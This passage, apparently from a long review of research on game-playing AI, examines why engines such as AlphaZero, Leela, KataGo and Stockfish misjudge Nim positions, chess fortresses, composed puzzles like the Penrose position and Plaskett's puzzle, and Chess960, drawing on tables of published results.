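|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, which leaves two (0010 in binary) and makes every count even. The answer depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even). Hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning, so a network gains nothing from recognising part of the position.

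Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on games with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the value network picked the right winner in about 90 per cent of positions. With six, its accuracy was a little above 60 per cent, and with seven it was close to 50 per cent, about the same as guessing.

In the position above, the policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters, which loses. The table shows the share of visits that went to the only winning move, both in this position and in a six-heap position.

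| Simulations | Five heaps: 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Six heaps: 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% |

In the five-heap position, these shares amount to one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in more than 4 million. The whole five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, so checking each one once would find the answer almost immediately, but the search used nearly all its simulations on the wrong moves. The visit counts suggest that the winning move got a poor value on its first visit, and that the search then rarely returned to it because its prior was tiny. In the six-heap position, the policy network's top-ranked move had a prior of only 47.4 per cent, so the search tried the alternatives more often and corrected the error. From the starting position with seven heaps, where the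 two networks gave almost no guidance, 4 million simulations found none of the three winning moves.

Two control experiments tested whether parity was the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every five-heap position. The policy table reached about 80 per cent accuracy, twice the policy network's, but the value table did no better than the value network. In the second, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But that strategy is to take one counter at a time, so this control mainly confirms that the program could learn an easy rule. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they tried only a limited range of networks and settings.

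Zhou and Riis looked for similar failures in chess, using a large Leela network from 2021. In a pawn endgame built to imitate Nim, the policy network gave a prior probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The value network evaluated both moves correctly, and the search found the right one after three nodes. In a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five even after searching more than a million nodes. The winning rook move had a prior of 16.5 per cent, but its estimated value was slightly below that of a tempting check. Zhou and Riis note that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. This is a single position, and they chose it because Leela failed in it.

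Some Go endgames are related in structure to Nim and split into separate areas that a mathematical method can solve exactly. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* reports Asmaul Husna's tests of KataGo on such problems. Raising the search from 100 to more than 100,000 nodes brought only small and inconsistent gains. In one position the only winning move had a prior of 10 per cent, and KataGo never chose it in 200,000 nodes. It estimated the winning side's chances at only 30 to 34 per cent. Husna also played out 120 positions that White should win by half a point. An exact solver won all 120 as White against KataGo with 100 nodes, while KataGo won 109 as White against the solver. Such narrow margins are a severe test, and KataGo's mistakes here lost far fewer points than losing a ring of stones would.

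### What this means for a network tested alone

More visits quickly correct a bad prior if the value network rates the right move highly. When the value is wrong at first but improves a few moves later, the correction can take thousands of visits, which may be more than a program has time for in a fast game. When the same misjudgement recurs throughout a branch, as it does with rings, even millions of visits may not correct it.

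Training helps explain why errors of the last two kinds persist. AlphaZero's policy network gets a useful correction only if the 800-simulation search used in training finds the right move. In the Kc3 position, that search would miss the right move, so the training target would repeat the mistake. The value network could still learn from the result of the game, but only if the opponent went on to find the draw.

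It is therefore hard to judge the full program's strength from the errors its network makes without search, or to judge what the network has learned from the program's strength. In the tablebase results, the policy network made mistakes even when checkmate was near, which is some evidence for the heuristic account. The sudden correction in the d4 position also fits that account, under which search should help little until the tree reaches positions where the result is obvious. But 400 simulations were enough to correct most of Leela's endgame mistakes, so its value network must usually have judged the positions a few moves ahead well enough to guide the search.

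Most of these results come from networks of 2021 to 2023. Leela's newer, stronger networks probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an error in the prior or the value will still affect the search the same way.

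## Why do chess engines misjudge fortresses and composed positions?

In most of the endgames above, a longer search eventually found the right move. In some chess positions, though, an engine keeps returning the same wrong evaluation however long it searches, while a decent human player can work out the correct result in a minute or two. Many of these positions are fortresses, where the side with less material can draw because it has a defence that the other side cannot break.

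Zahavy and colleagues include a very simple fortress in their test positions. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. (Letters give the column and numbers the row, counted from White's side.) An extra bishop normally wins, but here the six pawns block one another, and Black's three all stand on dark squares, which White's light-squared bishop can never attack. White's king can't win a pawn on its own either, because the g7 pawn defends f6, the f6 pawn defends e5, and Black's king stays close enough to guard g7. Black moves the king back and forth between f8 and e7 until the game is drawn.

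Suppose an engine searches this position 20 moves ahead. White is still a bishop up at the end of every line, so the engine evaluates the position as winning for White. A 30-move search gives the same result. White makes no progress in any line, but that is also true of many won positions in which the winning side needs time to regroup. The rules eventually settle the result, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away, beyond the reach of either search.

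A person solves the position by noticing that nothing can change. This is true of every position White could reach, so no single line of play can show it. A computer could prove the draw by checking every arrangement of the pieces. With the pawns locked, only the kings and the bishop can move, so there are at most 64 × 64 × 32 × 2 = 262,144 arrangements, counting whose turn it is. A program could work through each of them once almost immediately. Tablebases come from calculations of this kind, but they stop at seven pieces and this position has nine.

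Zahavy and colleagues also included versions with four and nine white bishops, all on light squares. Each extra bishop multiplies the number of arrangements by about 30 and makes White's material advantage look more decisive, but the reasoning about colours stays the same.

### The Penrose position

The best-known position of this kind is by the physicist Roger Penrose, who offered it as a way to learn what is special about the human brain. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are trapped behind locked pawns on the left side of the board and cannot move unless White captures something. Only the bishops are free, and all three move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another. Any other move loses. Copeland, in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't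 Understand*, written when Stockfish 13 was current, observes that people easily see that neither side can make progress, while engines report an easy win for Black.

Zahavy and colleagues made 16 variants of the position and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, running well below full strength, evaluated many of them. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. Replacing the second bishop with three pawns, which are worth about the same, made the evaluation right again, and adding a fourth pawn made it wrong. In another variant, they gave White many light-squared bishops, and Stockfish evaluated the position as a win for White. All these positions are draws for the same reason, so the evaluation depended on features that don't affect the result, mostly the amount of material.

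### What practice on the puzzles taught AlphaZero

To find out why such positions are hard, Zahavy and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero and tested them on two collections. The Penrose set has 53 positions, which the program must classify as wins, draws or losses. An answer counts as correct if the program's evaluation after searching is within 0.25 of the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Challenge set has 15 longer puzzles, chosen to trick engines, and the program must find every move of each solution.

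These experiments used what the researchers call the fast configuration, which cuts training from about a week to less than a day but produces a much weaker program. The program ran a million search simulations per position. In some versions, half of the self-play games began from puzzle positions. The program never received the solutions and had to find them by playing.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
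|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also from later positions in the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also more random choice of early moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also starts closer to the 50-move draw | 94.11% | 100% |
| Starts from 36 Penrose-set positions, test on 17 others chosen at random | – | 88.24% |
| Starts from 36 Penrose-set positions, test on the original Penrose position and its variants | – | 11.76% |

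The same kind of network and tree search could therefore solve nearly all the puzzles after practice. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that computers can, in principle, solve them. AlphaZero had trouble because it had never encountered such positions and because, even when it started from them, it didn't always happen to find the right sequence of moves. Starting some games closer to the 50-move limit helped because the draw then came sooner.

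The last two rows show more about what the network learned. In the random split, the practice positions included some closely related to those in the test, and the program got 15 of 17 right. In the other test, the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variants. The program practised on the remaining 36 positions, which included variants of a second Penrose composition, along with other fortresses and blocked positions. It got 2 of 17 right.

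That score is worse than it looks, because 15 of the 17 positions are draws and a program that always answered "draw" would have scored 88 per cent. Most of the 36 practice positions were draws too, yet the network hadn't learned even the crude rule that a badly outnumbered side may well draw if the pawns are locked. As with KataGo's rings, practice helped with very similar positions but hardly at all with others, though the sample is small and the program was weak.

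### What the network and the search each got wrong

In the original Penrose position, the version of AlphaZero that had not been trained on puzzles gave about equal probability to every legal move. Its value network predicted a win for White, which has only a king and four pawns. Search then changed the prediction to a loss for White, which was also wrong because the position is a draw.

Search did better in Penrose's second composition, where White has just two legal moves and both draw. The value network again predicted a White win, but the search lowered the estimate to a draw.

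In one of the Challenge puzzles, search overturned a correct judgement. At the first step, the policy network favoured the correct move, a knight capture, and the value network correctly rated the resulting position as a draw, though it wrongly rated the other moves as wins. After a million simulations, AlphaZero rated all the moves as about equally likely to lose. Two steps later in the puzzle, the value network predicted a win after every legal move, although only one king move avoids defeat.

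After the network trained on the puzzles, its value estimates for the Penrose positions were accurate both with and without search. In the original Penrose position, the estimates indicated a draw after king moves to light squares and a loss after the other moves. The search procedure hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the network.

### How do other engines score?

The figure of 3.64 per cent is a poor measure of AlphaZero's general ability. An appendix to the same paper gives much higher scores for AlphaZero, alongside those of three conventional engines, using a shorter and a longer search. The conventional engines had two minutes for the shorter search and 20 minutes for the longer one, while AlphaZero had one million and 100 million simulations.

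| Program | Penrose set, shorter search | Penrose set, longer search | Challenge set, shorter search | Challenge set, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Diverse team, choosing one answer | 41.5% | 49.7% | 17.8% | 42.2% |
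| Diverse team, at least one player right | 43.4% | 54.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The paper doesn't explain why AlphaZero scored 3.64 per cent in one experiment and 40.9 per cent in another with the same number of simulations. According to the appendix, these versions were fully trained. The paper also mentions a stricter tolerance of 0.1 for the Penrose set, which might account for some of the gap.

At least 38 of the 53 Penrose-set positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would therefore score at least 72 per cent, more than any engine in the table. Most of the engines' errors consist of evaluating a drawn position as a win for one side.

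More search helped on some positions much more than others. With a hundred times as many simulations, AlphaZero gained 4 percentage points on the Penrose set and 34 on a collection of 200 puzzles that enthusiasts had chosen because engines found them hard. This fits the idea that search helps with long combinations but does little for fortresses. But with ten times as much thinking time, Stockfish 15 gained 14 points on the Penrose set and only 8 on the 200 puzzles, four-fifths of which it had already solved. Search evidently does settle some blocked positions, perhaps those where the pieces have few moves left.

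Crystal is a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis adapted for solving problems. It contains code to detect fortresses and discards fewer unpromising lines. With two minutes per position, it beat Stockfish 15 by 12 points on the Penrose set, but by only 2 with 20 minutes. Even with its specialized code, it got about four in ten positions wrong.

### Would a team of different players do better?

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of up to ten players inside a single network, in the hope that their blind spots would differ. An extra input identified the player. All but one received a bonus for placing their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate, and the bonus shrank to zero once they differed enough. The team played as many games in total as a single AlphaZero.

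Each player searches the puzzle separately, and a fixed rule then picks one answer, usually that of the player with the highest evaluation. With the longer search, this method scored 49.7 per cent on the Penrose set, compared with AlphaZero's 45.3, and 42.2 per cent on the Challenge set, compared with 30.0. But the team's best single player did just as well on both sets. The larger gains appear only if a puzzle counts as solved when any of the ten players solves it, and in practice a user wouldn't know which player was right. Penrose puzzles also have only three possible results, so ten varied guesses are bound to include the right one more often than a single guess.

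On 560 Lichess puzzles, a team of different players solved more than its best player did with the same number of tries, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. This suggests that some of AlphaZero's errors are specific to one network and wouldn't appear in another that plays about equally well. In games from 74 lopsided openings, the team scored about 50 Elo points above AlphaZero, though it chose which player to use for each opening based on the results of other games in that opening.

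Hedinn Steingrimsson, a chess grandmaster, suggested in 2021 that a varied group of players might solve more fortresses. He altered known fortresses by adding or removing pieces, then tested several Leela networks on them. Zahavy and colleagues report that even the best network failed on some positions after a million simulations. Often Leela hadn't explored the right move enough, and it did better when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of one and guided it through the stages of a position. In other cases it chose the right move but misjudged the position, which a score based only on moves would have counted as a success.

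### Plaskett's puzzle

Some composed positions baffle engines for a different reason. Their solution is a forced line, so enough search in the right place will find it. Gijs van Breukelen composed a famous example in 1970. It became known as Plaskett's puzzle after the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is far behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution starts with two knight checks and then gives up more material, including the knight. (The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the checkmate, though White still wins. Moving one black knight repairs it.)

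Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 on an ordinary desktop processor. In the original version, after 77 seconds and at a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, Stockfish evaluated Black as ahead by nearly three pawns, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. It found the win after 18 minutes, at depth 39. In the corrected version, it took 24 minutes to report the forced mate, at depth 37. Stockfish searches moves that look poor less deeply, which probably delayed finding the sacrifice, but it searches those lines more deeply as the nominal depth grows.

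Leela didn't solve the corrected puzzle in 60 million nodes. Its policy network gave the winning knight check a prior of 7.4 per cent and another knight move 15.8 per cent. The search then spent 92.5 per cent of its nodes on the other move and 7.4 per cent on the check. Until the search reaches the checkmate, White seems to be giving away one piece after another in a lost position.

When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Leela's network therefore guided the search very well after that move. In the failed attempt, about 4.4 million of Leela's 60 million nodes (7.4 per cent) came after the right move, not far short of the 5.5 million it needed. At that rate, a search of about 75 million nodes might have succeeded.

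Engines misjudge both Plaskett's puzzle and the Penrose position because the material is misleading. A broad search eventually solves Plaskett's puzzle, but the Penrose position requires better evaluation.

### Fortresses that a network recognises

A network can provide that judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, built a fortress. Monroe and Chalmers gave a position from the game to a transformer with 243 million parameters, trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. The only drawing move is king to g7, and the policy network gave it a probability of 92.8 per cent in a single pass. The value output put the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent and of a loss at 21.5 per cent.

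Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and put White ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate a three-pawn lead with a more than 99 per cent chance of winning.

Monroe and Chalmers's second example is a trapped piece. In a game that Leela won as Black, it pushed a pawn that permanently trapped a white rook on b3. The transformer ranked that move first, with a probability of 37 per cent. Although Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, its evaluation turned against White only several moves later. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn on b2, so that the rook could no longer be trapped. The probability of the pawn push fell to 4.8 per cent, and the chance of a draw rose from 54 to 78 per cent even though White had one pawn fewer. The network's choice therefore depended on the detail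 that makes the trap work, which a rule that merely rewarded pushing pawns near rooks would not explain.

A value network can learn from training that a fortress is a draw, even when a search of billions of nodes doesn't reveal it. If a fortress holds in a self-play game, the game may end in a draw 100 moves later, far beyond the reach of any search, and every position along the way then trains the network to predict a draw. Stockfish's network, at least in 2021, learned instead to imitate a moderately deep search, which gives a winning score in a fortress.

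The same explanation accounts for AlphaZero's failures on the Penrose set. Self-play will eventually produce the defences that work in ordinary games, but it won't produce a queen and two rooks trapped behind their own pawns. The networks seem to evaluate fortresses well when similar ones appeared in training, whether or not a search could prove the draw.

*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) annotates an April 2025 game in which Leela built another fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position as practically won. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen, after which White's queen and rooks had no way into Black's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves, then sacrificed its rooks to open the position, but made no progress. The game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

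People can misjudge fortresses too. McShane compares the game with one from 1970 between two juniors, Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. Hazai, in a bad position, offered his queen for a knight to close the board. Petrosian took it at once and could only draw, but he would have won by delaying the capture. According to Copeland, engines also take the queen.

Monroe and Chalmers helped develop the networks they describe, and they picked these positions because they are striking. The positions show what a network can do, but not how often. In the newer Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested, the links between squares vary with the whole position. One reason they give for this design is that distant squares have less to do with each other when the pawns are fixed. The design should help the network judge blocked positions, but that needs testing, and there seems to be no published trial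 of Stockfish 18 or 19, or of the latest Leela networks, on a large set of fortresses.

### Do these mistakes count against search?

A program could examine every line of the nine-bishop position to a depth of 40 half-moves, then count the pieces, and still report an easy win for White. Misjudging a fortress therefore doesn't show that an engine lacks search. Stockfish relied more on search than Leela did, yet it made this mistake in their games, while Leela's network, trained on the outcomes of games, judged the position correctly.

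Fortresses are therefore awkward evidence for the heuristic account. If Leela's network is a bundle of pattern-based rules, those rules were the stronger part of the program in these positions. It would be odd to cite Stockfish's failure as proof that networks can only match patterns.

The results of Zahavy and colleagues fit the heuristic account better. Their network learned to judge one family of blocked positions but failed almost completely on another, although the same kind of reasoning solves both. Still, as with rings in Go, the network's evaluation of positions failed to carry over, and an internal search would need that evaluation too.

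Fortress errors do count as evidence about search if "search" means Wentworth's general-purpose search, which can simplify a problem by dropping a constraint. Dropping the rule that players alternate moves solves the Penrose position at once. Even if Black could make any number of bishop moves in a row, the bishops would never reach a light square, so they could never attack a king that stays on light squares. A procedure that could invent such simplified problems would solve the position whatever its training had contained. Neither AlphaZero's network nor the tree search around it managed anything equivalent, and neither did Stockfish's search, which programmers wrote and which nobody would call a bundle of heuristics.

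### Why do the gaps remain?

Engines have dominated human players for decades despite these errors, and their developers have had little reason to fix them. According to Monroe and colleagues, the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Each change must do well in games between versions of the program, and fortresses seldom decide those games.

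Some invented numbers show how little incentive developers have to make engines recognise fortresses. Suppose that code for detecting them saves half a point in one game out of 1,000, which is worth about 0.35 Elo between evenly matched programs. Suppose also that the code slows the program by 1 per cent, and that doubling the program's speed adds 50 Elo. The slowdown then lowers its rating by about 0.7 Elo, twice what the code gains. The developers would be right to reject the code, even though it fixes a mistake that any spectator can see.

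An opponent could make such positions less rare by aiming for them, as the adversaries did in Go. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, did this in 2008 against Rybka, then the leading engine, in a game with three minutes per side. He locked the position and then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka evaluated its position as winning, although its extra material was useless. As the 50-move draw approached, Rybka gave up a pawn to avoid it, and Nakamura went on to win.

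Zahavy and colleagues note that successes like this became rarer as engines improved. The human player must survive long enough to close the position, and a fortress that holds usually earns only a draw, whereas capturing a ring of stones in Go wins the game. McShane reports that in 2025 a version of Leela tuned for handicap play beat Nakamura 14–2 in fast online games, starting each game without one of its knights.

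## How well does chess skill carry over to Chess960 and to changed rules?

Fortresses and composed puzzles are unusual positions in ordinary chess. Researchers have also tested chess networks on altered versions of the game.

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, including the ordinary one. The bishops must start on opposite-coloured squares and the king between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The goal and rules are the same as in ordinary chess, apart from the details of castling.

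Some tests use boards that no real game could produce, such as boards with more knights than a player could ever have. They show whether a network can apply the rules for moving pieces when nothing else about the position is familiar.

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black, who starts with the normal pieces, has to capture everything White has to win. White still wins by checkmate. Of the three changes, only Horde tests whether a network can apply its skill to a new goal.

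### Do the rules carry over?

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the fullest set of these tests in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, which plays without tree search, to predict Stockfish 16's top-rated move. They took their training positions from Ruoss and colleagues' collection of about 528 million, and removed some 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

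The network receives the board as a line of text and picks one of 1,968 possible moves. It can choose an illegal one. The researchers tested it on about 1,000 positions of each kind and compared its choices with Stockfish 17's.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten | Puzzles fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
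| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% | – |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% | 54.7% |
| Games, extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% | – |
| Games, bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% | – |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% | – |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% | – |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% | – |

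The crowded boards have up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king. A player can have at most ten knights in a real game, the original two plus eight promoted pawns. The network still chose a legal move nine times out of ten, so it can't simply have memorised the legal moves for each position.

In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. A pinned piece shields its own king from attack, so moving it out of the way is illegal. The network correctly handled nearly all of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. In one of the four failures, it chose a queen move that would have checkmated White but exposed Black's own king, so it had apparently detected the attack but not the pin.

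The network solved four percentage points fewer of these puzzles than of the ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that difference could be chance. The network's tactical skill therefore seems to carry over to positions with an extra queen.

The lower figures for move quality are harder to interpret. Even two versions of Stockfish chose the same move in only about 63 per cent of a sample of ordinary positions. With an extra queen on the board, many moves may win, and against a lone king nearly any move might. The 2 per cent agreement on the crowded boards doesn't mean that 98 per cent of the network's moves were bad.

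### Other networks break the rules more often

A network that receives only a list of the moves played has a harder task than one that receives the current board at every turn, because it must work out where the pieces are. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 networks that receive only the moves. In each game, an opponent played legal moves as White and tried to provoke an illegal reply. Its best method was to check every legal move and play the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

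Balogh and Jelasity report that the networks trained on the largest collections of games played legal moves more than 99.7 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. One of the most reliable networks had trained on 16 million human games, yet the opponent provoked an illegal move from it in about 39 per cent of games that began with openings from its training data. The figure rose to 67 per cent when games began with ten random moves by each side, and to 86 per cent when they began with 30. A single illegal move in a long game counts as a success for the opponent, so these figures aren't comparable with the rates in the table above. But the increase shows that the network follows the rules less reliably when the game is less familiar.

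Losing track of the pieces doesn't seem to be the main cause of the illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple decoder to read the board from the network's internal activity. In one of their attacks, about four-fifths of this network's illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. The network's activity contained the information needed to rule out these moves, but the network didn't use it properly when choosing a move.

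Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found a much steeper decline in general-purpose language models. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- positions reached by ten random moves from each side and absent from the database
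- boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked for a move with as little written reasoning as each model allowed. Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the familiar positions, 8.2 per cent of those reached by random moves and 51.6 per cent of the random boards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 per cent. Some of these were notation errors rather than misunderstandings of chess, since 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers weren't valid chess notation. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

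GPT-5 chose much better moves when it did more written reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by its loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Raising the amount of reasoning from minimal to moderate cut the average loss by 65 per cent on random boards, to 299, and by 77 per cent in familiar positions, to 12. Because the relative improvement was smaller on random boards, they suggest that reasoning mainly makes better use of what a model has memorised. However, the absolute improvement was far larger on random boards, at about 550 centipawns compared with 40. A model that used the extra steps to work out legal moves and their consequences could produce the same figures.

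### How much strength does a new starting position cost?

A player can know the rules perfectly and still play Chess960 badly. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer (9 million parameters) on Lichess. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary fast chess and 1539 in Chess960, mostly against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 515-point gap would give the weaker player an expected score of about 5 per cent. They concluded that the change was too great for their models, though they didn't test the larger ones.

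Mészáros and colleagues got two apparently conflicting results with their larger network. It lost a lot of strength in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. The table also includes its results in Horde, where its tournament opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports many chess variants.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
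|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Relative Elo in the tournament | +88 | −110 | −350 |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players rated below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of its Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |

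The tournament ratings average zero, so when the network's rating fell by 198 points, its five opponents' ratings rose by about 40 on average. The network therefore lost about 238 points relative to them.

A Lichess rating depends on how well the other players in the same pool do. Many human players memorise openings, which are useless in Chess960. If everyone in the pool lost 200 points' worth of skill, nobody's rating would change. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this explains the different results, because Stockfish searches the same way in both games. It would also explain why a slightly higher rating placed the network above a smaller share of players.

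The opponents also differed in other ways. The network's ordinary Lichess rating comes from bullet chess, which is played very fast, and 86 per cent of those games were against programs, compared with 43 per cent in Chess960. In Chess960 it scored 30 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2041. If they had all been equally strong, the Elo formula would give it a rating near 1890. Its actual rating of 1571 suggests that their strength varied very widely, from players it could beat to programs it had no chance against.

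Repeated positions may also have lowered the rating in ordinary chess. A game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input doesn't include earlier positions, so it can't detect the repetition. It drew 41 per cent of its bullet games but only 14 per cent of its Chess960 games. If many of the bullet draws came from winning positions, its ordinary rating understates how well it plays.

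### What might have gone wrong besides unfamiliarity?

The tournament gives the better evidence, but it is also an imperfect test. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, while the ordinary games began with well-known openings. The network therefore skipped the part of Chess960 least like its training data, and games played from the first move might have shown a larger drop in performance.

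Castling is another difficulty. In ordinary chess, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook jumps to the king's other side. In Chess960, the king and rook finish on the same squares as in ordinary castling, wherever they started. Chess programs usually write Chess960 castling as the king moving onto its own rook's square. A king on e1 and a rook on h1 would castle with "e1h1", but in the networks' training data that text could only describe a rook or queen moving from e1 to h1. A network that writes the ordinary "e1g1" might not castle at all, depending on the software. Neither Ruoss and colleagues nor Mészáros and colleagues explain how they handled this. A player who can't castle would be weaker even if its search were good.

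Illegal moves could also account for part of the drop. The network's illegal-move rate in Chess960 was 0.64 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly, a game of 40 moves has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with about 3 per cent in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues don't say what happened after an illegal move. If it lost the game, the network could have dropped many points without otherwise playing worse.

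The network's choice of first move avoids most of these problems. Mészáros and colleagues counted the moves that the network and Stockfish chose as White in the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions.

| First move | Network | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's pawn two squares (d4) | 360 | 150 |
| Queen's bishop's pawn two squares (c4) | 335 | 117 |
| King's pawn two squares (e4) | 70 | 148 |
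| King's bishop's pawn two squares (f4) | 44 | 124 |
| Any other pawn move | 42 | 394 |
| A legal knight move | 74 | 26 |
| An illegal move | 34 | 0 |

(The pawns' names refer to the pieces behind them in ordinary chess.)

The network played d4 or c4 in 72 per cent of the positions, compared with 28 per cent for Stockfish. These are popular first moves in ordinary chess, and the network kept playing them even when the pieces they usually help were on different squares. Every pawn move of one or two squares is legal at the start, so all 34 illegal moves must have been moves of other pieces. Some may have been the usual knight moves from squares that had no knight in the new starting position.

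The network still adapted a little to the arrangement, though it relied heavily on its usual openings. The programs chose the same move in 22.7 per cent of the positions, compared with about 12 per cent if each had picked at random from its own column of moves.

This favours the heuristic account but doesn't rule out internal look-ahead. Nothing decisive is likely to happen within a few moves of the start, so a short search using evaluations learned from ordinary chess might well lead to the ordinary moves. The network's good results in the unfamiliar puzzles, where a few exact moves decide the result, would also make sense if its tactics carried over better than its general judgement. However, those puzzles had extra queens or oddly placed bishops rather than shuffled starting positions, so the comparison is indirect.

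### Do superhuman programs cope better?

Neither of these networks is superhuman. The one trained by Mészáros and colleagues is an average player on Lichess, although it has as many parameters as the strongest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. This is probably partly because it learned only which move was best, while the stronger one learned the value of every legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues compared the two methods in small networks trained on the same number of games, the network that learned only the best move was rated 492 Elo points lower. A weak network may have learned habits that a stronger one would have replaced with something more general.

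The best evidence on stronger programs comes from the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running competition between chess engines. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the scores of the matches Stockfish has won there. The table adds up Stockfish's finals against Leela since their first Chess960 final in November 2020, excluding the knockout cups. Some events shuffle each side's pieces separately, so the two starting lineups no longer mirror each other.

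| Starting positions | Finals | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 8 | 209 | 471 | 120 | 44.4% |
| Chess960 | 4 | 53 | 113 | 34 | 45.3% |
| Each side shuffled separately | 6 | 90 | 144 | 66 | 46.0% |

Leela did about as well against Stockfish with shuffled pieces as in ordinary chess, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. If Leela had lost 238 Elo points relative to Stockfish, as the network of Mészáros and colleagues did relative to its opponents, Leela's score would have fallen to about 17 per cent.

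The comparison is limited because the matches took place in different years with different versions of both programs, and Stockfish's evaluation network may also lose accuracy in shuffled positions. The results also don't show how much Chess960 Leela's networks had trained on. Some developers prepare for these events. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Fischer Random Chess final to cap quadruple crown* reports that in 2022 the engine Ethereal used a network optimised for Chess960. Ethereal finished ahead of Leela on a tiebreak in an early group, but Leela and Stockfish both scored heavily against it in the final league.

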